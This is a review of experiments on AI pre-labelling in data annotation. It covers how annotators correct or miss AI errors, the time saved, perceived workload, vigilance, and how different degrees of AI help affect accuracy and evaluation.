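In *Accelerating Clinical Text Annotation in Underrepresented Languages*, Xu, Loftsson and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of missing and wrong pre-labels separately. They had 32 staff at Lausanne University Hospital mark names, dates and other identifying details in French medical records. The pre-labels came from a simple set of rules with 86% recall and 75% precision. The researchers removed half of the pre-labels for some annotators. For others, they kept all the pre-labels but changed the category or boundaries of 60% or 80% of them.

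| Pre-labels | Seconds per text, with and without | Boundary errors, with and without |
|---|---|---|
| All, unaltered | 6.1 and 9.1 | 3% and 13% |
| Half removed | 6.0 and 9.2 | 6% and 8% |
| 60% corrupted | 8.1 and 6.0 | 3% and 3% |
| 80% corrupted | 7.6 and 6.6 | 10% and 2% |

Annotators saved just as much time when half of the pre-labels were removed, but corrupted pre-labels made them slower than unaided annotators. At the highest level of corruption, they also made several times as many errors. The direction of these effects fits the explanation of the DALPHI result, but their sizes are uncertain. Each row compares two groups of about four people, so one careless annotator could shift a figure considerably. Boundary error rates in the unaided groups ranged from 2% to 13%, although these groups worked on different texts.

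The threshold also depends on whether the aim is accuracy or speed. Felt, Ringger and colleagues (2012), in *First Results in a Study Evaluating Pre-annotation and Correction Propagation*, tested pre-labels for the grammar of words in classical Syriac. In their preliminary analysis, pre-labels improved annotators' accuracy once they were at least 60% accurate, but had to be at least 80% accurate to improve speed. One would expect a gap in this direction if annotators catch most errors, because correcting them improves the labels but takes time.

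In one image-labelling study, a weak detector saved a lot of time without clearly changing the quality of the labels. Leimkühler, Gravemeier and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning object detection as an assistance system*, asked 30 people to draw boxes around the scratches in 20 photographs of damaged cars. Half of them started from boxes drawn by a detector that found 43% of the scratches, and 53% of its boxes were correct.

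| | Detector alone | People without pre-labels | People with pre-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 53% | 53% | 61% |
| Recall | 43% | 51% | 59% |
| Time for 20 images | not applicable | 10.8 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

The halving of the time was highly significant, but the gains in precision and recall were not. Based on the reported test statistics, the true change in recall could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 20. Leimkühler and colleagues conclude that the pre-labels did not harm quality, but the results only make a large loss unlikely and do not rule out a small one.

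The formula implies that if these annotators deleted 5% of the detector's correct boxes, they found only about a third of the scratches it had missed. Those missed scratches may have been faint ones that unaided people miss too. When the researchers required an overlap (IoU) above 0.75 instead of 0.50, the unaided group did better. They did not test this difference for significance, but it is consistent with aided annotators leaving the detector's roughly placed boxes where they were. What counts as an error is also somewhat unclear, because one annotator may draw a single box around a scratch that another divides in two. The detector had learned from expert labels, so its boxes may have shown annotators which convention to follow.

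### When annotators expect errors

Annotators' expectations can change how often they correct an AI even when its output stays the same. Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation*, showed people short webcam videos of students, each with a model's estimate of how engaged the student was, from 0 to 100%. Participants could agree or enter their own figure. In the first condition, they saw the model's real estimates. In the second, the researchers subtracted each estimate from 100, so that 90 became 10. In the third, they showed the real estimates again but told participants that the model had performed poorly in the past. Twenty-nine people completed all three conditions.

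Participants mostly agreed with the real estimates and mostly disagreed with the inverted ones. After the warning about poor performance, agreement and disagreement were more balanced, and 13 people changed estimates, more than in either other condition. The link between condition and agreement was strong (Cramér's V was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1). Some participants found the inverted estimates frustrating to correct.

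The warning probably raised o in the formula, since people changed more estimates even though the model had not become any worse. But the study did not score the final ratings against a gold standard, so we can't tell whether the changes made them better or worse. The conditions also differed in more than the model's reliability. The trial with real estimates came first and used different questions, and people who had already seen inverted estimates may have been suspicious without a warning. Inverted estimates are also unusually easy to catch when the original was extreme. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing AI ratings of teaching videos detected 29% of planted two-point errors and 55% of planted four-point errors.

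A warning might still be useful if it makes people look harder. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who received a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who did not. The two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had been wrong, at 24% and 21% respectively.

### Rare errors

The low reliability levels in these experiments were realistic when the researchers chose them. In 2018, Greinacher and Horn described 90% recall as out of reach for many languages and subjects. Current language models often do better without any training on the task. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from public comments on US regulations, one of the researchers checked a sample of 102 labels assigned by a model and upheld 97. The checker could see the model's label while deciding, which may have made agreement more likely, and models can still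 produce much weaker pre-labels on unfamiliar tasks. But for many projects, the AI's accuracy is now well above that of unaided annotators, and the important question is whether checking its labels improves them further.

By the formula, it does only if annotators fix more labels than they spoil:

(1 − r) × (1 − u) × c > r × o

If the AI is right 95% of the time and annotators correctly fix 60% of its errors, their review improves the labels only if they reject fewer than 3.2% of the correct ones. If the AI is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to 0.6%, and few people are that consistent on a task that requires judgement.

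Research on other kinds of decisions suggests that this is a real problem. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update that includes many studies of generative AI, still finds that people with AI do about half a standard deviation better than people alone, but on average about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Results vary widely between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to any single project.

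Checking works better when people can verify an answer quickly. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases met a list of legal requirements. The case files averaged 55 pages. Some students received AI recommendations that quoted the relevant passages and highlighted them in the file. These students were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than unaided students, with the largest gains on requirements that needed a long search.

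Errors may also be harder to notice when they are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of them, even though they knew the proportion in advance. They missed a smaller share when half of the cells were cancerous. A majority vote among seven students didn't help, because most of them tended to miss the same cells. The students saw no pre-labels, so this is only an analogy, but if people miss wrong pre-labels in the same way, u will rise as the AI improves and its errors become rarer.

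The most reliable AI in the labelling experiments above was a simulated one with 90% recall. Testing a more accurate AI directly would require annotators to check many items. If the AI is right 99% of the time, an annotator sees about one wrong pre-label in every 100 items. Measuring an undercorrection rate near 50% to within about six percentage points takes roughly 300 wrong pre-labels, and therefore about 30,000 checked items.

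## Does AI assistance reduce mental workload?

Checking labels is different work from producing them, so AI assistance can change how hard annotation feels even when it saves no time. In most experiments that measured perceived workload, people reported less of it with AI. But most sessions were short, some experiments changed other conditions along with the AI assistance, and annotators who have stopped checking carefully may also report low workload.

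### From producing labels to checking them

With pre-labels, the AI does most of the drawing and naming in the quarry photograph, but the annotator still has to inspect each box and search for any cones the AI missed. Pre-labels therefore nearly always reduce physical work, but they reduce mental work only if judging a proposed answer is easier than finding one.

Seeing that "Network Complaints" fits the customer's message probably takes less thought than picking it from 21 labels. But if two categories are nearly alike, the annotator still has to compare them, so the pre-label saves little more than a click. A wrong pre-label can add effort, because an annotator who disagrees with it has to work out whether the pre-label or their own reading is wrong. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis about programming,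 that AI reduces the effort of producing a solution and increases the effort of evaluating one.

The effect of AI assistance on mental workload seems to depend on whether the AI is right. In *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 54 people to read evidence and judge 12 claims true or false. Each person saw four claims without AI advice, four with correct advice and four with wrong advice. On a 7-point scale, they rated their mental load at 3.56 without advice, 3.18 with correct advice and 3.38 with wrong advice. Only correct advice lowered it significantly. Greinacher and Horn found that only pre-labels with 90% recall lowered reported workload. In an experiment on interface design, colouring labels by the AI's uncertainty left reported workload unchanged.

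### What annotators report

*AIANO* (Khattab, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) compared a new annotation tool with Label Studio, a widely used one. Fifteen people used both tools, in random order. They received questions, searched 60 short German documents for the answers, highlighted the relevant passages and wrote a response. In AIANO, a language model could draft the response from the highlighted passages. The median time was 10 minutes with Label Studio and 6 with AIANO, and reported workload was also lower with AIANO. The table gives median NASA-TLX scores.

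| Scale | Label Studio | AIANO |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 34.17 | 22.5 |
| Mental demand | 35 | 15 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 5 |
| Temporal demand | 30 | 15 |
| Performance (0 is good) | 45 | 15 |
| Effort | 35 | 15 |
| Frustration | 50 | 10 |

All of these differences were significant except the one in temporal demand. But the experiment compared two whole tools, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI. AIANO also had full-text search, which Label Studio lacked. Participants complained that Label Studio had trouble opening and closing documents and made it hard to copy text, which may explain much of the 40-point gap in frustration. Participants also found more of the relevant documents with AIANO (88% against 78%), but the language model probably didn't cause that gain, because it worked from passages that people had already found. Khattab and colleagues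 did not record how often participants used the AI. Testing AIANO with the language model switched off would have separated the model's effect from that of the rest of the tool.

A better tool can greatly reduce reported workload. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) found that people who labelled conversations in a purpose-built interface reported significantly less workload than people who used a spreadsheet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many labels they completed.

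*MarkupLens* (He, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2024) varied the amount of AI help within the same tool. It asked 36 design students to watch a video of a cyclist in city traffic and write notes that could inform safer cycling policies. One group worked without AI. For the second group, the tool highlighted a random half of the cars, bikes and pedestrians that a model had detected, and for the third it highlighted all of them. Median overall workload was 58.40 without AI, 42.02 with half of the detections and 32.74 with all of them. Both AI groups had significantly lower workload than the unaided group, but the difference between the two AI groups was not significant. Mental demand was 57 without AI, 33 with half of the detections and 23 with all of them. The time taken did not differ significantly between the groups.

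However, these designers did not have to correct the AI's detections. The highlights spared them from noting every car and pedestrian, and they did a different kind of work with the AI's support. Unaided designers wrote an average of 26 notes of about two words each, such as "big trucks", while those with full support averaged 13 notes of about seven words, many of which explained why a situation was dangerous. AI assistance might not reduce workload as much for an annotator who has to verify every highlighted object.

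Manual labelling was the most mentally demanding of four tasks in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (Wang, Karwankar and colleagues, 2026), a study of a platform called AI4OSN. Eighteen people set up a project, searched for social media posts, labelled at least 25 posts as relevant or not, and then drew conclusions from an AI-generated analysis. They rated the mental demand of labelling at 3.83 on a 7-point scale, compared with 3.06 for searching, 2.06 for setup and 2.00 for the AI-assisted analysis. Labelling also took the longest, at 14 minutes on average, compared with 4 minutes for the analysis.

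The drop from 3.83 to 2.00 does not measure the effect of AI on labelling. Reading a summary is a different task from labelling posts, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, so Wang and colleagues say they cannot isolate the AI's contribution. During the labelling task, participants also wrote instructions for an AI labeller and compared its labels with their own, so the 3.83 is not a score for purely manual work. The comparison may have added to the load, since their final labels still differed from the AI's on 52% of posts on average.

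The most enthusiastic reports come from *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025). A language model labeled 150 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with the moral value each expressed, such as fairness or liberty, and with who was acting on whom. Nine people then accepted or corrected the labels, which came with explanations. All nine said the explanations reduced their cognitive load. Eight rated the task hard or very hard without labels and explanations, and eight rated it easy with them. They also reported being over 60% less exhausted after batches with explanations than after batches without.

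This is weak evidence. Islam and Goldwasser recruited the nine unpaid participants through their academic networks. Asking participants directly whether explanations reduce cognitive load also encourages them to say yes. The paper does not describe a comparable batch that people labelled from scratch, so the ratings for unaided work may be partly guesses.

### The strain of watching for rare errors

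When the AI is nearly always right, checking its labels resembles the tasks in vigilance research, where people watch for rare signals over long periods. They typically start to miss more signals after 20 to 30 minutes, and sometimes within five.

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed evidence that vigilance tasks are mentally demanding even though people have almost nothing to do. People report high workload after these tasks, and the workload rises when the signals are harder to process. Blood flow in the brain, measured by ultrasound, changes as performance declines. People also become less engaged and more distressed, especially when the task is difficult. Warm and colleagues say that their findings apply to most jobs in which people monitor machines.

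Psychologists disagree about why performance declines. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) describe two explanations, that the task gives people too little to do, so their attention drifts, or that sustained attention wears them out. Grier and colleagues (2003) favour exhaustion, while Helton and Russell (2015) mention attempts to combine the two accounts. The disagreement matters for annotation because the remedies differ. Bored annotators might do better with more active work, such as labelling some items from scratch. The same change could make exhausted annotators perform worse, and they would benefit more from breaks.

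Checking pre-labels is also easier than watching a radar screen in some ways. Annotators usually set their own pace, can look at an item twice and have to respond to each one, whereas a radar signal may vanish while the operator's attention is elsewhere. It is unclear how much these differences help. The experiments with AIANO and *MarkupLens* don't settle the question, because their participants worked for only about 10 minutes in each condition, which is usually too short for a decline in vigilance to appear. Annotators may find checking harder after three hours than they do in the first 10 minutes.

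### Motivation and boredom after AI help ends

AI assistance may also affect how people feel about work they do without it. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Some participants used ChatGPT for the first of two tasks and did the second alone, while others did both alone. The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. AI improved performance on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. People who switched from AI to working alone felt more in control, but less motivated and more bored. Intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%, according to Fortune (2025).

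Researchers writing for managers on the American Association for Physician Leadership's website suggest that AI often removes the most demanding parts of a task, which can also be the most interesting. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2026) similarly warns that giving people a passive role early in creative work can reduce their satisfaction and the quality of the result.

Annotators face the same switch if a project supplies pre-labels for easy items and leaves the hard ones blank. They would then reach the items that most need their attention right after a stretch of easier work. But this is an extrapolation from writing tasks. The effect on annotators could well be smaller, because repeatedly choosing one of 21 labels may offer little enjoyment even without AI.

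The switch could also distort experiments in which the same people work with and without AI. People rate a task partly against the previous one, so someone who moves from AIANO to Label Studio may rate Label Studio as more frustrating than if they had never used AIANO. Randomising the order stops this contrast from consistently favouring the second tool, but the contrast could still exaggerate the difference between the tools. Comparing only the first tool each person used would avoid the problem, but with 15 participants that leaves seven or eight people per group.

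### When "workload" means the number of corrections

*Biological data annotation via a human-augmenting AI-based labeling system* (Van der Wal, Jhun and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that learns to classify cells in microscope images while a pathologist labels them. After about 30 examples, it starts to propose labels for the remaining cells. Seven pathologists tested it on four types of cell, in patches of roughly 200 cells. The system cut their workload by an average of 90.6%, with individual results from 66% to 100%. However, "workload" here does not mean felt effort.

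Van der Wal and colleagues define workload as the share of the AI's predictions that the annotator changes, which is the "share changed" in the time model above. A value of 1 means labelling without AI. The measure leaves out the effort of checking correctly labelled cells, and it falls when annotators miss errors. If the AI labels 180 of 200 cells correctly, a careful pathologist changes 20 labels and has a workload of 0.1, while one who accepts every label without looking has a workload of 0.

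The smallest reported reduction, 83.1%, was for eosinophils, white blood cells that people can easily confuse with red blood cells. A smaller reduction would make sense if the AI made more mistakes on these cells. The resemblance may also have made them harder for pathologists to check, which a count of corrections would not measure.

In a separate test, van der Wal and colleagues trained models on data that pathologists had labelled with and without the system. The models trained on the assisted data performed slightly better, by 4.34% on the researchers' measure. This makes it less likely that pathologists often accepted the system's suggestions carelessly. However, the system also chose which parts of the image to label next, so the gain could have come from a more varied set of cells even if the labels were no more accurate.

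### Measuring effort without asking

Questionnaires measure the mental effort that people notice and are willing to report. Other measures don't depend on self-report. In a secondary-task test, an annotator who is labelling might also have to press a key whenever a tone sounds. Slower responses to the tone suggest that the labelling leaves less attention to spare. Pupils also tend to widen during mental effort, and heart rate and sweating can change.

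A literature search found no annotation experiment that used secondary tasks, pupil size or heart rate to compare mental workload at different levels of AI assistance, though the search may have missed some. In *A Cognitive Cost Model of Annotations Based on Eye-Tracking Data*, Tomanek, Hahn and colleagues (2010) used eye movements to study the effort of annotating text, but they varied the context and the difficulty of the language instead of the amount of AI help.

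Studies of programmers suggest that physiological measurements of mental workload are feasible. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded pupil size, heart rate and self-rated effort with and without AI. In *Using CognitIDE to Capture Developers' Cognitive Load via Physiological Activity* (2025), programmers' pupils widened and their skin responses increased during tasks compared with a baseline recording, but the heart data were too noisy to use. Pupils also react to light, so a bright panel of AI suggestions could change pupil size even if effort stayed the same.

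The eye-tracking in *MarkupLens* is the closest thing to an objective measure of workload in an annotation study. Designers with AI support blinked less often, moved their eyes between points less often, and fixated on points more often but for less time each. *MarkupLens* interprets these results as a sign of lower cognitive load, in agreement with the questionnaires.

That interpretation is doubtful. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* associates less blinking with higher load, because people suppress blinks while reading, though it calls the expected direction uncertain. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, people fixated more and reported the highest load when they had no AI advice. The coloured highlights in *MarkupLens* could have drawn the designers' eyes whether or not the task became easier. The effects are also implausibly large.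 The amount of AI support accounts for 99% of the variance in blink rate, although people's blink rates normally differ a lot. An error in the analysis seems more likely than an effect that strong.

Sun and colleagues tested how well eye movements and pupil size predict the mental workload people report. Their best models correctly classified a person's workload as high or low about 66% of the time. The relationship also changed depending on whether people had no advice, correct advice or wrong advice, so a pattern that indicates high effort in unaided work may mean something else when the same person is checking an AI's answers.

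### Less effort or less checking?

Suppose two annotators check the same 100 pre-labels, ten of which are wrong. Both give the work a NASA-TLX workload score of 25, down from 45 when they labelled without AI assistance. All these figures are invented.

| | Careful annotator | Careless annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 8 s | 2 s |
| Labels changed | 8% | 0% |
| Wrong pre-labels accepted | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
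| Final accuracy | 98% | 90% |

A careful annotator and a careless one can have the same workload score, and the careless one looks better on time and number of corrections. The careless annotator could even get a better NASA-TLX score, because people rate their own success on its performance scale and don't know about the errors they missed. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, average confidence rose from 5.22 to 5.93 out of 7 with correct advice and to 5.79 with wrong advice, while accuracy did not change significantly.

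In the morality-frames study, annotators accepted 90.79% of the AI's labels by majority vote when they saw explanations and 64.81% when they did not. Islam and Goldwasser treat these figures as the AI's accuracy, but if annotators judged the same labels in both conditions, as the paper's description suggests, only their willingness to accept the labels changed. The explanations may have helped them recognise correct labels they would otherwise have rejected, or made wrong labels sound convincing. Either effect would make the work less tiring. Comparing the labels with an independent gold standard could have shown which had happened.

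Sun and colleagues provide better evidence that AI can help people work efficiently. Their participants looked at the evidence less when the AI's advice was correct than when they had no advice, and they reported less load. When the advice was wrong, they looked at the evidence more than when it was correct. They got 78% of claims right without advice, 77% with correct advice and 82% with wrong advice, so reading less did not noticeably reduce their accuracy, and wrong advice did not mislead them overall. But half of the advice in this experiment was wrong, and after each item with advice, the researchers asked participants whether the AI had been correct. Annotators have much less reason to keep checking the evidence if their AI errs once in a hundred items and nobody asks them whether it was correct.

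## What changes as assistance goes from a hint to a ready-made label?

Most experiments on AI-assisted labelling compare one form of help with no help, so they can show that pre-labels save time or influence people's answers, but not whether a hint would have done the same. A few experiments gave annotators three or more degrees of help on the same task. None found that annotators became steadily faster, more accurate and less burdened as the AI did more.

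### From a line of text to a highlighted label

Schroeder and colleagues came closest to varying only the form of the help. Their 410 crowdworkers read excerpts from group conversations, about 600 characters each, and tagged them with every theme that applied. The main test used 200 excerpts about vaccines and the pandemic in New York and 20 possible tags, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". One group worked unaided. A second saw GPT-4's tags in a line below the excerpt, and a third saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. For the fourth, the same tags were already highlighted in the answer form. Five people tagged each excerpt under each condition.

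Workers took longer with suggestions, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. They spent 54.3 seconds per excerpt without help, 78 with written suggestions, 78.8 with suggestions disclosed as AI and 66.2 with highlighted tags. Rating the suggestions accounts for some of the extra time, though how much is unknown. It doesn't explain the 12-second difference between written and highlighted tags, because both groups had to rate them. Workers with highlighted tags were probably faster because they didn't have to transfer the tags from a line of text to seven separate questions. With only about 50 people per group, some of the difference could also be chance.

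The suggestions strongly affected which tags people chose. Without help, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's tags. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were shown. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's tags without help and 28% to 38% with suggestions, with the 38% in the group that saw highlighted tags. A plain line of text therefore produced most of the shift, and highlighting added ten percentage points at most.

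Telling workers that the tags came from AI made little difference. The majority figures for the three assisted groups were within six points of each other, and the groups rated the suggestions about equally helpful. These results are consistent with anchoring but do not prove it.

It is harder to say whether the labels got better or worse, because the only reference was the unassisted majority. The suggestions may have reminded people of tags they had overlooked in a list of 20, or persuaded them to accept tags they would otherwise have rejected. The unassisted majority applied the tag "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while the majority with written suggestions applied it to 19. That made it as common as "Getting back to normal", which had been four times as common without suggestions. A health department using these labels to learn why people got vaccinated would get different results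 from each set.

Workers with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. The failure rate on the check questions mixed in with the excerpts was 11.6% over all conditions and did not change significantly with assistance, so suggestions did not make people stop reading altogether. But these questions had clear answers, which at least 13 of 15 people had agreed on in a pilot, so they don't test whether a suggestion sways people on ambiguous excerpts.

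The shift in labels also made GPT-4 appear better. The same GPT-4 output had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the majority labels of unaided workers, and 0.79 when scored against those of workers who had seen its written suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when scored against labels shaped by its own suggestions. For one of the tags about community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The suggestions changed nothing for the tag on which GPT-4 already matched unaided workers best, at 0.81.

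If a team had workers review GPT-4's tags and then used the reviewed tags to evaluate GPT-4, it would greatly overestimate how closely the model matches independent human judgement. Even the lightest form of help in this experiment caused this problem.

### From a list of options to a finished annotation

Every form of help in the tagging experiment gave annotators an answer, whereas a ranked list leaves more of the choice to them. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) compared no help, a list and finished annotations on a much harder task. Participants marked medical terms in hospital notes and matched each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. The abbreviation "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student. The paper calls its 18 participants clinicians,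 though 14 were still in medical school.

In the first part, five people had only a search box. Six others also got a list of ten recommended concepts whenever they highlighted a term, and the list contained a correct concept 83% of the time. For the remaining seven, the researchers removed the correct concept from the list for some terms, which lowered that figure to 73%.

Both lists halved the median time per term, from 6 seconds to 3. When the correct concept was on the list, people took 2 seconds. For terms the model couldn't handle, people with a list took 10 seconds, the same as people without one. A bad list therefore added almost no time, presumably because people could ignore it and search as usual, which they can't do with a wrong pre-label.

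The full list did not clearly change accuracy. The median participant correctly marked and matched 80% of the gold-standard terms with the full list and 76% without one, but the difference was not significant. Participants with the full list marked significantly more terms, an average of 375 compared with 337. Levy and colleagues suggest that the list made the work less tiring, but they did not measure workload.

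People mostly knew when to look beyond the list. With the full list, they searched for 17% of the terms when the correct concept was there and 85% when the model had failed to find it. They had more trouble with the weakened list. When the researchers had removed the correct concept, people searched for 73% of the terms and got only 53% right, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some settled for a near miss, such as "ultrasonography" for a heart ultrasound. People seem to have judged the list partly by whether they expected the model to recognize the term.

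In the second part, everyone had the full list, and most also received finished annotations that gave both the term and its concept. These covered 76% of the gold-standard terms. The marked terms were all genuine, and 85% of the concepts were correct. One group also saw a flag on each concept showing whether the model was confident in it, and another got 21 extra annotations on words that nobody should have marked.

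Participants still corrected wrong concepts, but they were slightly more reluctant to remove annotations that should not have been there and added fewer of their own. In the exit survey, they said they had been thorough. The groups had only three to five people, so the size of these effects is very uncertain.

The drop in added annotations is plausible given how the two forms of help work. A list appears only after the annotator has highlighted something, so the annotator still has to find all the terms alone. Finished annotations already cover some of them, and a note with dozens of marks can look complete.

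By contrast, Greinacher and Horn's participants found more names when pre-labels marked only half of them. The tasks may explain the difference. Most people can recognise the name of a person or a company, but annotators of hospital notes have to decide what counts as a medical concept. They may read a missing mark on a doubtful term as a decision that the term doesn't count.

### Adding more help of a different kind

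Neuberger and colleagues tested two aids separately and together. Their participants read two-sentence descriptions of business processes and marked the elements, such as people, activities and decision points, and the relations between them. One aid was a set of AI recommendations that people could confirm, edit or discard. The other was a flow chart that the software drew from the annotator's existing marks, so that gaps would show up as missing steps. The table shows changes relative to working with neither aid. The first four rows use the researchers' adapted NASA-TLX scales.

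| | Flow chart only | Recommendations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | −4 | −25 | −21 |
| Effort | −5 | −22 | −21 |
| Frustration | −4 | −20 | −19 |
| Uncertainty | −5 | −21 | −24 |
| F1 for elements | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| F1 for relations | −0.03 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Time per text | 68 s more | 24 s less | 56 s more |

Nearly all the benefit came from the recommendations. They significantly lowered every workload score and significantly raised both F1 scores, with or without the flow chart. The flow chart alone did not significantly change workload or quality. It also seems to have taken time to read, although the only significant difference in time was between the flow chart alone and the recommendations alone. Neuberger and colleagues note that their automatically generated charts had awkward labels and layouts, so a better chart might have helped more.

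The published differences imply that unaided participants had an F1 of about 0.66 for elements and 0.58 for relations, the AI alone had about 0.70 and 0.65, and participants who saw its recommendations had about 0.80 on both. People and AI together therefore did better than either alone. The AI was somewhat more accurate than the people, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that in such cases the combination usually does worse than the AI alone. The annotators here could see the whole text at a glance, which may have made the AI's errors easy to spot.

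Recommendations also helped beginners catch up. Without help, the 18 people with little or no experience of process modelling scored significantly lower than the 10 with at least a year of it. With recommendations, the gap disappeared. With the flow chart alone, the beginners still scored lower, but the difference was no longer significant. Neuberger and colleagues conclude that the chart closed the gap too, which goes further than their results, because a real gap can easily fail to reach significance in a comparison of 28 people.

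Lin and Mutludogan's study covers the widest range of set-ups, but it is a master's thesis with three annotators, two of whom were the authors. The annotators drew boxes on 150 images of quarries and construction sites, either by hand or starting from the output of different detectors. YOLO was trained on labelled images of the study's object classes, while OWL-ViT searches for objects named in a text prompt.

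| Workflow | Annotator | Seconds per image | Boxes proposed | Accepted unchanged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2 | 47.5 | 0 | not applicable | not given |
| OWL-ViT only | 1 | 16.9 | 17 | 88% | 0.72 |
| YOLO only | 3 | 17 to 23 | 236 | 72% | 0.75 |
| Both detectors, boxes shown separately | 3 | 17 to 23 | 253 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Both detectors, prompts from an image-description model | 2 | 11.8 | 256 | 78% | 0.71 |
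| Both detectors in sequence, boxes merged | 1 | 4.6 | 237 | 81% | 0.74 |

The merged workflow was ten times as fast as drawing by hand, but this difference can't be attributed to the AI assistance alone. The two annotators must have worked at very different speeds, or one of them already knew the images from an earlier round. OWL-ViT on its own proposed only 17 boxes for all 150 images, so annotator 1 drew nearly everything by hand in that workflow, yet took 16.9 seconds, about a third of annotator 2's time by hand.

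Comparing each annotator only with themselves gives a more consistent result. Annotator 1 was 73% faster with merged boxes than with almost no AI help, and annotator 2 was 75% faster with AI than by hand. The AI may well have saved both annotators about three quarters of their time. If so, the merged workflow has no real advantage over the one with an image-description model. But the thesis did not balance the order of the workflows, so practice could have inflated both figures.

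The thesis gives no F1 for manual labels, so it doesn't show whether AI assistance made labels more accurate. Agreement between the three annotators, measured on 50 other images, barely varied, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 for manual labels and between 0.80 and 0.86 for AI-assisted ones. Seeing the same AI suggestions can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Lin and Mutludogan also asked 12 Volvo employees to try four of the workflows on about ten images each and then interviewed them. All of them found that drawing by hand took the most effort. They generally preferred the merged workflow, in which they mostly had to accept or reject single boxes. When the two detectors' boxes appeared separately, several people found the screen crowded and struggled to choose between overlapping boxes. That workflow had the highest F1 and recall but the lowest acceptance rate.

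How the AI fits into the tool also affects workload. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) compared three ways of writing training examples for database software. Each example pairs a question in plain English with the query that answers it. People worked by hand, with ChatGPT or with SQLsynth, a dedicated tool built around a language model. Ratings differed significantly on five NASA-TLX scales, and SQLsynth users reported less load than either of the other groups. One participant said that SQLsynth's questions were not always accurate but gave them a draft to revise. ChatGPT can also draft questions and queries, so SQLsynth's advantage over it probably came from how it organised the work.

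### When the additional help is unreliable

More help can also make a task harder, especially if the AI is worse at the additional part. In *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling*, Hochheiser, Ning and colleagues (2016) asked people to find statements in the official information for prescription drugs about one drug changing how the body processes another. Participants worked first without help, then with the drug names already marked, then with both the drug names and the interactions marked, and finally without help again. Six people started and four finished, a drug expert and three students.

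| | No help | Drug names marked | Names and interactions marked | No help again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 of the four people | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| F1 of the AI alone | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Ease of use (5 is very easy) | 3.25 | 4.25 | 2.00 | not asked |

The F1 scores measure how well people found the interactions. The AI's scores cover all four sets of texts, including those where participants did not see its output. Participants found the task easiest with the drug names marked and hardest with everything marked. All four participants had their lowest or second-lowest F1 in the condition with the most help.

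The drop in F1 from 0.77 to 0.56 overstates the harm, because each condition used different texts and the AI's own score suggests that the first set was easier than the others. When the annotators went back to working without help, they reached only 0.63. Their F1 with full pre-labelling was 0.07 lower than that, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only four people.

The AI marked interactions poorly. It proposed 135, of which 42 were correct, and missed 109 of the 151 actual interactions. Participants rejected 92% to 100% of the false interactions, so undercorrection was close to zero, but they complained about having to delete them. Overcorrection was high, with participants leaving out 26% to 55% of the correct interactions and the expert leaving out the most. Hochheiser and colleagues suggest that the expert may have read the guidelines too strictly or relied on outside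 knowledge. Another possible explanation is that participants learned to delete the AI's suggestions without checking them carefully, because about two out of three were wrong.

Marking drug names is simpler than identifying interactions, so the AI's reliability may well have changed along with the degree of assistance. The study therefore doesn't show that partial help is better than full help. Annotators might have found full help the easiest if the AI had marked interactions accurately.

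### Does any measure change steadily?

The table summarises the studies with at least three degrees of help. It includes *MarkupLens*, the study of designers annotating a cycling video.

| Study | Degrees of help | AI reliability | Accuracy | Time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
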